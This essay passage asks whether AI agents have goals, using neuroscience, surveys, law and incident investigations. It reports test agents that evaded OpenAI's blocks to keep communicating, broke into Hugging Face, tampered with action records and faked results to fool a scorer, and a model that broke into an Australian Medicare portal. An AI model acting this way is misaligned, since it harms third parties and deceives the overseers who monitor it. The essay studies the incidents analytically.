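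Friedman and Duede's main example is the difference between believing something and accepting it for practical purposes. A lawyer may accept that her client is innocent while preparing his defence but doubt it at home. Belief and acceptance would both guide what she does and fit with her other assumptions, so someone probing her brain during the trial might not be able to tell which state she was in. They would have to see how she behaves when the evidence or the stakes change. Friedman and Duede think the same is true of language models, and that current methods are too coarse to detect the difference.

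Friedman and Duede also question a case in which evidence from inside a model seemed to count against its having intentions. When Claude planned to end a line with a particular rhyming word, an alternative rhyme still influenced how it wrote the line. One philosopher took this as a sign that the model was not really committed to its plan, as someone with an intention would be. Friedman and Duede reply that people often carry out a plan in a way that leaves a second option open, so the same internal evidence could show either a lack of commitment or sensible caution.

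Neuroscientists also use behaviour to interpret what happens inside brains. Some electric fish change their own electric signals when another fish's signals interfere with them. Scientists had mapped this response in detail by applying electrical signals to the whole fish. They realised only after watching fish hunt that signals reaching the whole body mostly come from other fish, while prey produce much narrower ones. This led them to a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed. Similarly, scientists call AGRP neurons hunger neurons because of what mice do when these neurons are active.

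Friedman and Duede would therefore start with behaviour and vary the model's training and standing instructions, the prompt, the tools it can use, and how much of the conversation it can see. They accept that internal methods are worth pursuing but doubt that these will provide the largest part of the explanation. That may underrate internal methods in the cases that worry people most. They mention that a model might behave differently when it detects that someone is observing it. If it does, its behaviour in tests may be misleading however much researchers vary the conditions, but an internal state that they have already linked to deception in other settings could reveal the problem. Researchers need behavioural evidence to label a state in the first place, but once they have tested the label widely, the state can provide evidence that the behaviour in front of them does not.

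### What still differs

Researchers can change what mice and language models pursue by strengthening certain states inside them. The systems that normally control those states are very different in the two cases.

A mouse's bodily needs help control its motives. Hormones that vary with how well fed the animal is regulate AGRP neurons, and a lack of sodium made the salt lever attractive. In a model, the text it is reading activates the vector for desperation, and nothing like a bodily need controls it. This difference is partly due to current design. Engineers could connect a robot's battery level to its preferences, so that a charging point became more attractive as the battery ran down. Jonas's followers might still deny that the robot needed electricity in the way a mouse needs food.

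What animals learn from experience also changes what they want later. The rats came to hate the salt lever within about 50 trials. A language model with fixed parameters can't change in this way, but keeping them fixed is also a design choice. Developers could keep updating a model while people use it, but they would then have to keep checking that its steering vectors still meant the same thing.

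The final difference is how long a motive lasts. A hungry mouse that falls asleep is still hungry when it wakes, because its body still lacks food. A model's activations do not outlast the session. A motive induced artificially in a mouse can be just as short-lived. The mouse's extra eating stops after researchers stop stimulating its AGRP neurons. A lasting condition of the body sustains natural hunger, and an agent's notes on an unfinished task could be a rough substitute for that condition. Developers who want agents to work on one project for weeks have a good reason to provide such notes.

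## How investigators infer an AI agent's motive

Researchers can steer a network or stimulate a mouse's neurons only while they have access to the network or the mouse. After an incident, investigators usually have to work from records, as detectives do. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then deactivated the model behind most of the activity, so outside investigators could not run it again.

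*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the agents' reasons. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from their report. They describe the agents as believing, hoping and wanting things, much as people describe one another.

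### What the agents did

OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test of skill at attacking software. Each agent had to use a specific weakness in a program to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. Each agent's instructions included a warning that it would fail if it used any other method. But many of the tasks were impossible by mistake. Wijk and colleagues give an estimate that 30–40% of the programs could not be attacked in the required way.

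OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Answers or the scorer?

At first, stealing answers seemed the obvious motive. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the models were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* also described the break-in as an attempt to steal solutions. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) writes that she expected the same when she began investigating.

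But the agents had little need for answers. Within hours of setting up their message board, they had worked out how to produce the right flag for any task. They had also read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded from it that a scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify anyone who had obtained the flag improperly. So they looked for ways to fool the scorer, and by July 10, the day before the main attack, most messages on the board were about this. Many agents hoped that records of other test runs, stored on Hugging Face, would show them how the scorer worked.

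A student who already has the answers to an exam but still breaks into the examiner's office is probably after something else, such as information about how the examiner catches cheats.

The agents were wrong about the scorer. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent got its flag, so the agents could have had full marks at once. Their mistake was reasonable, because the published code for ExploitGym does penalise flags obtained in unintended ways, as a reader pointed out on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*.

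This mistake helps to identify the motive. The real scoring rule cannot explain why agents spent days trying to defeat a check that OpenAI never made. Their work makes sense only given what they had read and wrongly concluded. False beliefs often explain people's actions too, as when a man runs for a train because he doesn't know the railway has cancelled it.

### How good the evidence is

Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning, and a copy of the message board. They sampled 100 messages at random and traced 93 to the exact action that sent them. They could therefore compare an agent's written reasoning with what it told other agents and what it did.

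They then had AI agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruits, and list each one's apparent reasons:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
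| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the 100 must have had both of the top two reasons, so these counts barely distinguish the two. The AI analysis also picked a primary motive for each agent, which was understanding the scorer for about 60% and finding solutions or records of other attempts for about 30%. If a quarter of the first group really wanted solutions, the two motives would tie at 45% each. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the classifications carefully, and they say the two motives were often hard to tell apart. Many agents had only a vague hope of finding something useful.

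For the analysis, the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. About 7% of the transcripts also contained results that agents had faked while testing ways to fool the scorer, though the fakes the investigators found were small and obvious. The experiments with hints showed that a model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced it.

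For these reasons the investigators say only that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by a wish to understand the scorer. Their best evidence is probably the agents' behaviour before the attack, because it doesn't depend on how an AI model classified anyone's reasons. Agents that could already produce every flag kept working for days on how to make a flag look honestly earned. This is stronger evidence of what the group was trying to do than of what any one member was trying to do.

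The case would be much stronger with evidence that agents used what they learned about the scorer to disguise their flags, but that evidence is missing. Many of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running early on July 12, probably because something outside shut them down. The investigators did not look closely at what the others finally submitted.

### How courts infer intention

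Courts have no access to a defendant's inner states either. In 1885 the English judge Charles Bowen remarked that a man's state of mind is as much a fact as the state of his digestion, though very difficult to prove. In 1968 the Supreme Court of California had to decide whether a killing was premeditated. It sorted the usual evidence into three kinds: planning, past dealings with the victim that suggested a motive, and a way of killing so exact that the killer must have had a design in mind.

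Statements are evidence too, especially those people made before the event and without a court in mind. In 1892 the US Supreme Court allowed a jury to consider letters in which a man told his family and his fiancée that he intended to travel with a certain companion. The agents' messages to one another are similar, since they were meant to get something done, not to explain the attack to investigators.

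Lawyers also distinguish intention from motive. A burglar intends to enter the house, and his motive may be money, revenge or a dare. Prosecutors usually have to prove the intention but not the motive. Intention is fairly easy to establish in the Hugging Face case, because agents wrote that they were trying to get into the company's systems and that nobody had authorised it. The investigators were asking the harder question of why the agents did this. Who should answer for the agents' actions is a separate question.

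### Inferences that carry over to agents

Some of a detective's inferences need no assumptions about human nature. A burglar or a program that already has one possible prize and keeps going is probably after another. Persistence around obstacles is also evidence of a goal in both cases. For example, on July 5 and 6 OpenAI took the agents' earlier message board offline and blocked the routes they had exploited. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents had found a different way to leave notes by July 8.

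What a person hides can show what he expects others to object to and who he thinks is looking. At least a fifth of the agents in the transcripts showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions. In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, the aim was always to trick the automated scorer, and agents very rarely wrote about hiding anything from humans. This fits the scorer motive well.

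Other inferences depend on knowing what people are like. Jurors often infer that a man who fires a gun at someone's chest means to kill, because adults know what bullets do and seldom fire them at people by accident. Investigators cannot assume that an AI agent foresees the results of its actions as an adult would. In this case they didn't need that assumption, because many agents wrote that the attack was outside the task.

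Self-sacrifice is harder to interpret. If a runner gives up a medal to help a rival who has fallen, spectators infer that she cares about him, because they know how much runners want medals. Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chances but would give the others useful information about the scorer. One of them had a very large budget left and hesitated, but reasoned that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero" because it had seen its flag improperly, so it may have given up very little. Another agent planned a similar experiment, judged that it might spoil its own result, and called it off minutes before submitting its work. Nothing in the records shows that ending a run is like dying for an agent, though an observer who assumed so would see heroism in the first case.

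The number of agents can also mislead. If 97 out of 100 strangers gave the same reason for joining a riot, each answer would add some evidence. Most of these agents were copies of one model, and all of them were reading the same message board, so their agreement is much weaker evidence. But copies also let the investigators watch nearly the same agent face the same temptation hundreds of times, which no detective can do with a human suspect. Over 90% of the agents on the board when the attack took off soon joined it, while at least one looked at what the others were doing, called it malicious and kept out.

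Experience with earlier agents was a poor guide too. Those agents had looked up answers or altered the tests they were supposed to pass, so Cotra reasonably guessed that the agents in this case wanted answer keys, but most of them did not.

### A habit or an assignment

A sceptic can accept all these records and still deny that the agents had any aim of their own, since they were perhaps repeating a pattern learned in training. According to OpenAI, agents in training began leaving notes for one another in May, when one of them needed a file it could not reach. The research model behind most of the attack was trained while agents had an unintended message board and internet access. If leaving notes had helped agents score well, training would have strengthened the habit. One OpenAI researcher added that agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they took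 on work that other agents assigned them.

The agents may only have been doing what people told them to. ExploitGym asks agents to attack software, and OpenAI calls the agents' actions a byproduct of trying to solve the test. A commenter on *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* doubted that "rogue agency" was the best description of a system that may just have been trying very hard to complete its task.

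The assignment explains why the agents started, but it explains their later actions poorly. The instructions ruled out other methods, and agents acknowledged this and carried on. One wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope, but that the task was impossible and its peers were also attacking. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the actions as misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks. The agents pursued a passing score, which OpenAI had wanted only as a sign that they had done the task properly. OpenAI set that target, but it could still be the agents' own goal, just as the accountant wanted to meet a deadline her manager had set.

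The learned pattern is a more serious rival explanation, and the evidence from July cannot rule it out. Clearing the message board did not remove anything the model had learned in training. The new way of leaving notes shows that the behaviour was flexible, but a habit as general as "when stuck, look for other agents" can also be flexible. The Decoder reported that METR had wanted such investigations to examine how an agent's "motives" arose from training. The agreement with OpenAI did not cover that question.

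### Observations that would separate the readings

A habit and an aim can produce the same behaviour in one setting and different behaviour when the setting changes, as with the mover on the grid. Researchers could give similar agents the same impossible tasks in a sealed copy of the test and change one thing at a time. The readings would then predict roughly the following:

| Change to the test | Agents seek a passing score | Agents repeat a learned habit | Agents follow whoever instructs them |
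|---|---|---|---|
| They learn that any correct flag will pass | Submit the flag and stop | Keep searching and posting notes | Continue if other agents tell them to |
| They can pass by reporting that a task is impossible | Report it | Often search anyway | Report it unless other agents object |
| The scorer's code is openly available | Read it and leave Hugging Face alone | Still try familiar sites | Go wherever other agents send them |

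The results would probably be mixed, since agents might seek a good score partly out of habit and partly because other agents told them to. The results would also depend on whether the agents believed what the researchers told them. An agent that suspected a trick might keep investigating the scorer even if it wanted only a passing score.

If agents passed the first of these tests by stopping, a sceptic could still call their pursuit of a good score a learned tendency and not a desire. But, as with the reworded warning about shutdown, a tendency general enough to cover new methods would support the same predictions as a desire. If the agents instead had a narrower habit, tied to message boards or particular websites, engineers could expect the behaviour to fade when they removed those cues, whereas agents seeking a score would look for another route.

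For prevention, it matters more which outcome the agents were after than whether they truly wanted it. If they had attacked Hugging Face for answer keys, removing the keys from its servers would have taken away their reason. But they could already produce the flags, so most would still have had a reason to attack. Telling them truthfully how OpenAI would score their work might have done more, although it would not have protected Hugging Face from agents with a different reason to break in.

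## Surveys of who is said to want something

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack wrote that the agents hoped for and wanted things. Psychologists have studied whether ordinary people also describe machines this way, and whether they require more of a machine than of a person before they do. The results depend heavily on whether researchers ask about planning, feeling or blame.

### Planning and longing

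*Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) drew on 2,399 online surveys from 2,040 people. Each survey covered either one mental capacity, such as the ability to feel pain, or one personal judgement, such as which characters the respondent liked. Respondents compared 13 characters in 78 pairs. The characters included a baby, a frog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet.

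The researchers averaged the ratings and looked for capacities whose scores rose and fell together from one character to the next. They found two groups. Experience included hunger, fear, pain, joy and desire, while Agency included self-control, memory, planning and thought. Respondents gave God a lot of Agency but little Experience. Kismet got a middle score for Agency and a low one for Experience.

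Both groups include something a critic might mean by a goal. The survey described desire as longing or hoping for things, and planning as making plans and working towards goals. A respondent could therefore think that a robot works towards goals without longing for anything. Soares means something close to this when he says that an AI wants something.

Agency and Experience were also linked to different moral judgements. Agency correlated more strongly with how much respondents thought a character would deserve punishment for causing a death (0.82, compared with 0.22 for Experience), while Experience correlated more strongly with how much it would pain them to harm the character (0.85, compared with 0.26 for Agency). So someone can blame an AI agent for deleting files and deny that it has interests without contradicting herself, if she thinks that blame depends on planning and interests depend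 on feeling.

These correlations come from average scores for only 13 characters, one of them a robot. *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life* (Weisman, Dweck and Markman, 2017) also objects that such comparisons may show how people think the characters differ, rather than how people divide up mental life. Its four studies found three groups of capacities, related to the body, the heart and the mind, and each group mixed Experience with Agency.

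### Companies that want things

In 2008 Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz asked people how natural it sounded to ascribe various mental states to a company, on a scale from 1 ("sounds weird") to 7 ("sounds natural"). Sytsma and Machery, in *How to study Folk Intuitions about Phenomenal Consciousness*, repeated this with 51 people at the University of Pittsburgh and got a similar pattern:

| What Acme Corporation is doing | Average rating |
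|---|---|
| Intends to release a new product | 6.5 |
| Wants to change its image | 6.1 |
| Is experiencing a sudden urge to advertise online | 4.0 |
| Is experiencing great joy | 2.9 |
| Is feeling excruciating pain | 1.6 |

People are evidently comfortable saying that something "wants" things even when they would hesitate to say it feels joy or pain. A critic who accepts that a company can want a new image therefore needs some reason besides a lack of feelings to deny that an AI agent can want anything. She could answer that a company consists of people who do have feelings, and that talk of its wants is shorthand for theirs. Some respondents may have thought the same, because they were rating how a sentence sounds, and a sentence like "The sun is trying to come out" can sound natural without being literally true.

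Knobe and Prinz also concluded that ordinary people have a concept of conscious experience and don't apply it to companies. In their test, "Acme Corp. regrets its recent decision" scored 6.1 and "Acme Corp. is feeling regret" scored 2.8. But only the first sentence mentions what the company regrets, and later studies with better-matched sentences did not find the difference.

Sytsma and Machery suggest that people may simply notice that a company cannot smile, laugh or wag its tail. This would also explain another of Knobe and Prinz's results. They described a chair that a sorceress had enchanted so that it could think, plan and complain. When they asked whether the chair could feel happy or sad, the average answer was 5.6 out of 7, compared with 1.8 for the company. If Sytsma and Machery are right, people should become more willing to attribute feelings to AI systems as those systems behave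 more like people, whatever the systems are made of.

### A robot that pollutes

Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, tested whether people ascribe guilty states of mind to machines. Their 513 American participants read about Jarvis, who manages potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was an employee, a company or "a robot equipped with artificial intelligence, which can make its own decisions". Jarvis knew about the pollution in only some versions. Either a dry season followed and many people fell ill, or heavy rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody did.

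Each participant read one of the 12 versions and gave ratings from 1 to 7. On average, participants ascribed knowledge and desire to the robot about as much as to the employee and the company. They mostly disagreed that Jarvis "wanted" to pollute the groundwater, whichever kind of agent Jarvis was, and judged the action about equally wrong in all three cases. With the other factors set aside, whether Jarvis knew of the danger accounted for about 22% of the variation in blame, and the kind of agent accounted for about 4%.

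The researchers then checked whether people meant this literally. Participants could agree or disagree that the robot knew, that it "knew" in quotation marks, that it had information, or that it was aware. They did not prefer the weaker wordings for the robot, although people speaking loosely should have.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because participants had already read in the story that Jarvis knew, and may have been repeating it. The researchers also offered the cautious wordings only for knowledge, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would have chosen "wanted" in quotation marks over plain "wanted". Other work suggests they might be more reluctant to attribute desire. According to Stuart and Kneer, Maartje de Graaf and Bertram Malle found that people explain the behaviour of both humans and robots by mental states, but mention needs and wants less often for robots.

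Stuart and Kneer think participants correctly noticed that an AI system is goal-directed and then wrongly inferred that it has mental states. But the ratings don't show that the inference is wrong, and an interpretationist could conclude from the same results that the participants were right. Surveys are good evidence of how people use the words "know" and "want", which partly determines what the words mean. They are much weaker evidence that a particular machine knows or wants anything, since most respondents don't know how it works.

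### The same act by a person and a machine

Stuart and Kneer used a single story, but Hidalgo and colleagues (2021), in *How Humans Judge Machines*, tested dozens on 5,904 Americans. Each participant read about either a person or a machine doing the same thing. In one story, a driver or a driverless car swerves to avoid a falling tree and seriously injures a pedestrian. In another, a politician or an algorithm tries to save a whole town from a tsunami, fails, and many people die.

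Participants tended to judge machines more harshly when the story involved physical harm, and people more harshly when it involved unfairness. They judged people more harshly for unfairness mostly because they thought a person was more likely than a machine to have intended it. The book concludes that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes.

Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022), in *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, put numbers on this. They asked 625 people in the UK to rate how harmful, intentional and wrong various acts by "Alice" were. Alice was either a human or one of four machines that the researchers described in different ways. They then fitted the formula

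*W* = *a* + *b*₁*H* + *b*₂*I* + *b*₃*HI*,

where *W* is wrongness, *H* is harm and *I* is intention, each running from 0 to 1. For a human, the fitted values of *a*, *b*₁, *b*₂ and *b*₃ were 0.161, 0.204, 0.372 and 0.226. For the machines together, they were 0.199, 0.334, 0.216 and 0.158. The formula then predicts these ratings of wrongness:

| Act | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Very harmful, wholly unintended | 0.37 | 0.53 |
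| Harmless, fully intended | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Very harmful, fully intended | 0.96 | 0.91 |

People therefore forgive a human's accident more readily than a machine's, but judge a human's failed attempt at harm more harshly. The slogan about intentions and outcomes is still an exaggeration, because a machine's apparent intention raised the rating considerably, and a very harmful act that it fully intended looked almost as bad as the same act by a human. The formula also predicts judgements of machines less well, accounting for about a quarter of the variation in their ratings, compared with about half for the human.

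The four descriptions of the machine in Zhang and colleagues' experiment help explain why people use different standards. When the description made Alice sound more capable of planning and acting, participants judged her more as they judged a human. Making her sound more capable of feeling had no such effect, so participants did not require a machine to feel anything before they took its intentions seriously. They seem to treat people and machines differently partly because they think the two differ in their ability to plan. That difference is relevant if it is real, but it may justify less of the double standard as AI agents get better at planning.

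### Where the blame goes

If a machine seems to have a mind, people may blame its makers or users less. *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (Kneer and Stuart, 2021) used a similar fertiliser story and varied how sophisticated the AI system was. Participants attributed more recklessness and blame to the more sophisticated systems, and correspondingly less blame to the human user. Some of this could be reasonable, because a farmer who relies on a crude program to choose a fertiliser takes a bigger risk than one who relies on an excellent program. But if participants excused him because the program seemed guilty, a company could escape blame by making its product look more independent than it is.

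*How Humans Judge Machines* reported a seemingly opposite result. In several of its stories, a company commissioned an offensive advertisement, and participants held the company more responsible if an AI system had designed the advertisement than if an employee had. The two findings are compatible because people may shift less blame from the company to an AI system than to an employee, but more to a sophisticated system than to a crude one.

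Stuart and Kneer's results for a robot suggest the same thing. When the robot knew of the danger, participants blamed it slightly less if people fell ill than if nobody did, the reverse of the usual pattern with humans. When people fell ill, but not otherwise, participants also agreed less strongly that the robot knew about the pollution than that the employee did, although the story said in both cases that Jarvis knew.

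Stuart and Kneer suggest that once there are victims, people look for a human who can answer for the damage, and so play down the machine's guilt. If so, people's view of what a machine knows depends partly on what they need the answer for. This would be the sort of double standard described in the parity argument, but the evidence is weak. Each version had only about 43 participants, and a difference in blame as large as the one they found would arise by chance nearly one time in 20. Stuart and Kneer also didn't ask participants whom else they blamed.

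### Opinions about real AI systems

Kismet and Jarvis are very different from the AI systems people now use. More recent surveys cover those systems, though their best-known results concern feeling more than wanting. In 2023 Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 Americans to rate, from 1 to 100, how capable ChatGPT was of having experiences. About two-thirds gave a rating above 1. In a 2023 survey published in 2025, Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues asked a representative sample of American adults whether any existing AI was sentient, and only about one in five said yes.

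Much of this gap probably comes from differences between the questions. Someone who thinks there is a small chance that ChatGPT feels something can choose 5 on a 100-point scale, but would not say yes when asked whether any AI is sentient. In 2025, Noemi Dreksler and colleagues published a third survey, which asked for probabilities. The median estimate of the chance that an AI with subjective experience would exist by 2024 was 5% among the American public and 1% among AI researchers.

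Few people are sure that AI systems feel anything, but many don't rule it out. These answers all date from 2024 or earlier, before agents like those that attacked Hugging Face existed, and opinion may have shifted since. They also don't show what the same people think about goals.

### Two standards in one person

To show that someone is inconsistent, researchers need at least two answers from the same person. Most of these experiments can't provide them, because each participant read about either a human or a machine. A difference between the two groups shows that the description affects judgements, but not that any one participant would defend both judgements if she saw them side by side. Students revised their bets when an experimenter pointed out the conflict, which suggests that many participants would not defend both.

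The closest to direct evidence is a study by Jaime Banks that Stuart and Kneer describe. In standard tests of whether people attribute mental states to others, participants treated robots and humans alike when the two behaved alike. But when Banks asked directly whether a particular robot had a mind, roughly 60% said no. Those people may have been inconsistent, or they may have thought that having a mind requires consciousness while having a false belief about where an object is does not.

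Studies with different participants show a similar contrast. Kneer found that people were as willing to say a robot intended to deceive as to say a human did, and to blame it for lying. Elzė Sigutė Mikalonytė and Kneer found that people were unwilling to ascribe artistic intentions to AI systems, even though they accepted that the results could be art. People may be more willing to see intention in a machine when it has done something blameworthy than when it has done something admirable. But lying is also easier than having an artistic vision, and the participants may only have been responding to that difference.

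A better test would ask about the same mental state each time and vary what depends on the answer. Researchers could describe an AI agent that deletes a company's backups while trying to finish a task, and ask respondents whether it intended to delete them. For different groups of respondents, the answer would decide whether the developer pays damages, whether the company may keep using the agent, or whether anyone should consider the agent's own interests. The same respondents would answer the same questions about a human contractor. They would be applying a double standard if they granted the agent an intention only when this suited the person they sympathised with, but did not judge the contractor this way. If they always granted the agent an intention and always denied that it had interests, they would be consistently holding that an AI system can intend to do something without having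 anything at stake.

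## Goals in claims about risk, welfare, liability and marketing

Survey respondents usually gain nothing by saying that a machine wants something, but companies, lawmakers and campaigners may gain a good deal by saying or denying it. Their documents show when they say it and when they deny it.

### A chatbot's bad advice

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back for $1,630.36 and then applied for a partial refund. The airline refused because its policy, stated on another page of the site, did not allow claims after travel.

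In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, considered the airline's argument that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that the airline had not explained this position and was in effect treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". He called the argument remarkable, since the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, including interest and fees.

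The phrase about a separate legal entity is Rivers's, and the argument he reports would have covered a human employee just as well, so the case does not show that Air Canada claimed its software had a mind. Rivers did not need to ask what the chatbot was trying to do. He asked whether Air Canada had taken reasonable care to make its information accurate, and said it made no difference whether the information came from a chatbot or an ordinary web page.

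### Risky agents without intentions

Many laws make liability depend on what someone intended or knew. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) say that current AI agents don't have intentions the way people do, and worry that companies could escape liability by handing work to software. They propose that courts presume, where necessary, that an AI program intends the foreseeable consequences of its actions. Courts would then ask whether the people who designed, trained and used the program had taken reasonable care. Replacing a human agent with an AI one would not lower the standard of care anyone owes.

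Ayres and Balkin deny that programs have intentions but say courts should presume them. These positions are consistent because they openly present the presumption as a legal device, one that courts already use on people. If an arsonist burns down a shop for the insurance, knowing that the owner is almost certain to die in the fire, a court can treat the death as intended even if he hoped she would escape.

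People sometimes deserve a more lenient test than programs do. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, the US Supreme Court required prosecutors to show that a man who sent threatening messages had some awareness of their effect, partly because people who fear prosecution may keep quiet when they have a right to speak. This reason for leniency does not apply to a program, which has no liberty to protect and does not censor itself out of fear. But a developer who fears lawsuits may make its program refuse harmless requests, so a strict rule can still limit what users can read.

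Defamation is an example of how the proposal would work. If a model falsely claims that someone committed a list of crimes, Ayres and Balkin would compare it to a badly designed product and ask whether its developer had tested it, filtered its output and warned users. They mention Mark Walters, who sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely said he had been accused of embezzlement. OpenAI won that case in 2025, and the judge considered whether OpenAI had been at fault, not what ChatGPT had meant.

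Goals still matter under this approach because they affect what a developer can foresee. If an agent in testing looks for another route whenever it meets an obstacle, a reasonable developer should expect it to try routes that nobody listed. A lawyer could use that evidence without claiming the agent has intentions.

In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) propose factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. They rely partly on experiments in which agents persisted with their goals. As the law firm Jones Walker explains, they separate whether something is a legal person from how courts assign intent and responsibility. A court could therefore find that an agent's conduct was intentional and make its developer pay without giving the agent any rights.

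Making AI systems legal persons would not by itself settle who pays. According to an abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan argues that non-human legal persons, from Roman associations to Hindu idols and rivers, have always acted through human officeholders whom the authorities could find, question and replace. An AI agent may have no such officeholder.

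### Denials written into law

The American states of Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024) have ruled out legal personhood for AI, in laws that also exclude animals and parts of the natural environment. These laws determine who can hold rights and duties, but do not address whether a machine wants anything.

Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in September 2025, would declare AI systems nonsentient, bar them from marrying, owning property or running companies, and make the people who own, use or develop them responsible for harm the systems cause. The bill went to a House committee that autumn and lapses if the legislature does not pass it by the end of 2026. A similar Missouri bill, the AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act, failed in 2025. Under that bill, calling a system "aligned" or "ethically trained" would not by itself have reduced anyone's liability.

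The reasons for holding owners and developers responsible would be just as good if the declaration about sentience turned out to be false. Owners pay when their dogs bite, even though dogs are sentient, and companies are legal persons even though they feel nothing. A legislature can decide who pays for damage without deciding whether a machine has experiences, which a vote cannot settle.

### The Medicare breach

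On June 18, 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI had asked it to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the model was supposed to use published statistics. When it had trouble finding them, it gained access to the non-public part of the portal, ran commands, retrieved internal files and credentials, and wrote files. OpenAI found no sign that it had accessed patient records.

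OpenAI discovered the breach in August, during a review that followed the Hugging Face incident. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that OpenAI told the Australian government on September 10, in an email to a publicly listed address. OpenAI apologised on September 28.

OpenAI's wording attributes actions to its models but intentions to the company. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) says that the models "accessed" the websites, and a sentence quoted by Edison in *Australia Plans New Law to Hold AI Companies Liable* says that the model "took actions that we had not authorised it to take". According to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026), OpenAI said, "We did not intend for this activity to occur."

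Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, spoke in the same way at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on October 6. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* quotes him as saying agents "can be used in an accidental way, which is what happened here". He added that others might do such things deliberately "if they have different intentions". He did not say what the model had been trying to do. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that when asked why OpenAI had not gone straight to ministers, he said staff had been thinking of the breach "as a technical situation".

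None of this is contradictory, because a company can fail to intend something that its agent worked hard to do. But "accidental" is a poor description of what happened. A farmer whose fence is hit by a falling tree only has to mend it, but if his dog digs under the fence to reach a neighbour's hens, he should expect it to dig somewhere else, even though he didn't intend that either. The Medicare model met an obstacle and found another way in, and OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving agents that took unintended actions. OpenAI's remedies also suit a system that may try again. It restricted the models' network access and now monitors them in real time during training, with an alarm for unauthorised use of the internet.

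Intention also matters to any prosecution. Australia's federal offence of unauthorised access to restricted data applies only to a person who intends to cause the access and knows it is unauthorised. The model is not a legal person, and OpenAI says it did not intend the access. In November the government accepted recommendations that could close this gap. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that one recommendation is to consider an offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to stop their models doing harm. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". Such an offence, like the rules Ayres and Balkin propose, would let a court convict a company without deciding what its model wanted. Edison expects legislation in 2027.

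### From desires to wellbeing

If AI systems have desires, people may owe them something. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, argue for this possibility by combining theories of desire with theories of what makes a life go well. In outline:

1. On most leading theories of desire, some AI agents have desires.
2. On a leading theory of wellbeing, a life goes well to the extent that its owner's desires are satisfied.
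3. If both are right, things can go well or badly for those agents.

Their main example is a set of agents that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023 for a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent combined a language model with a text file of its memories, plans and aims. One had the aim of planning a Valentine's Day party, and it invited the residents and asked what activities they would like. Dispositionalists and interpretationists can easily say that this agent wanted to hold a party. So can followers of Fodor, because the agent's file stated the aim in plain English and helped guide what it did.

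A critic may reply that nothing can be good or bad for a being that has no experiences. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini answer that many philosophers think a person's life can get better without any change in her experience, for example when something she wants comes about while she is asleep. They also imagine a being that behaves just like a person but experiences nothing. If nothing could be good for it, they say, giving it a constant experience of a blank white field should not change that. This example is less damaging to the view that consciousness must be part of the desire itself, because someone who holds that view can agree that the white field would change nothing.

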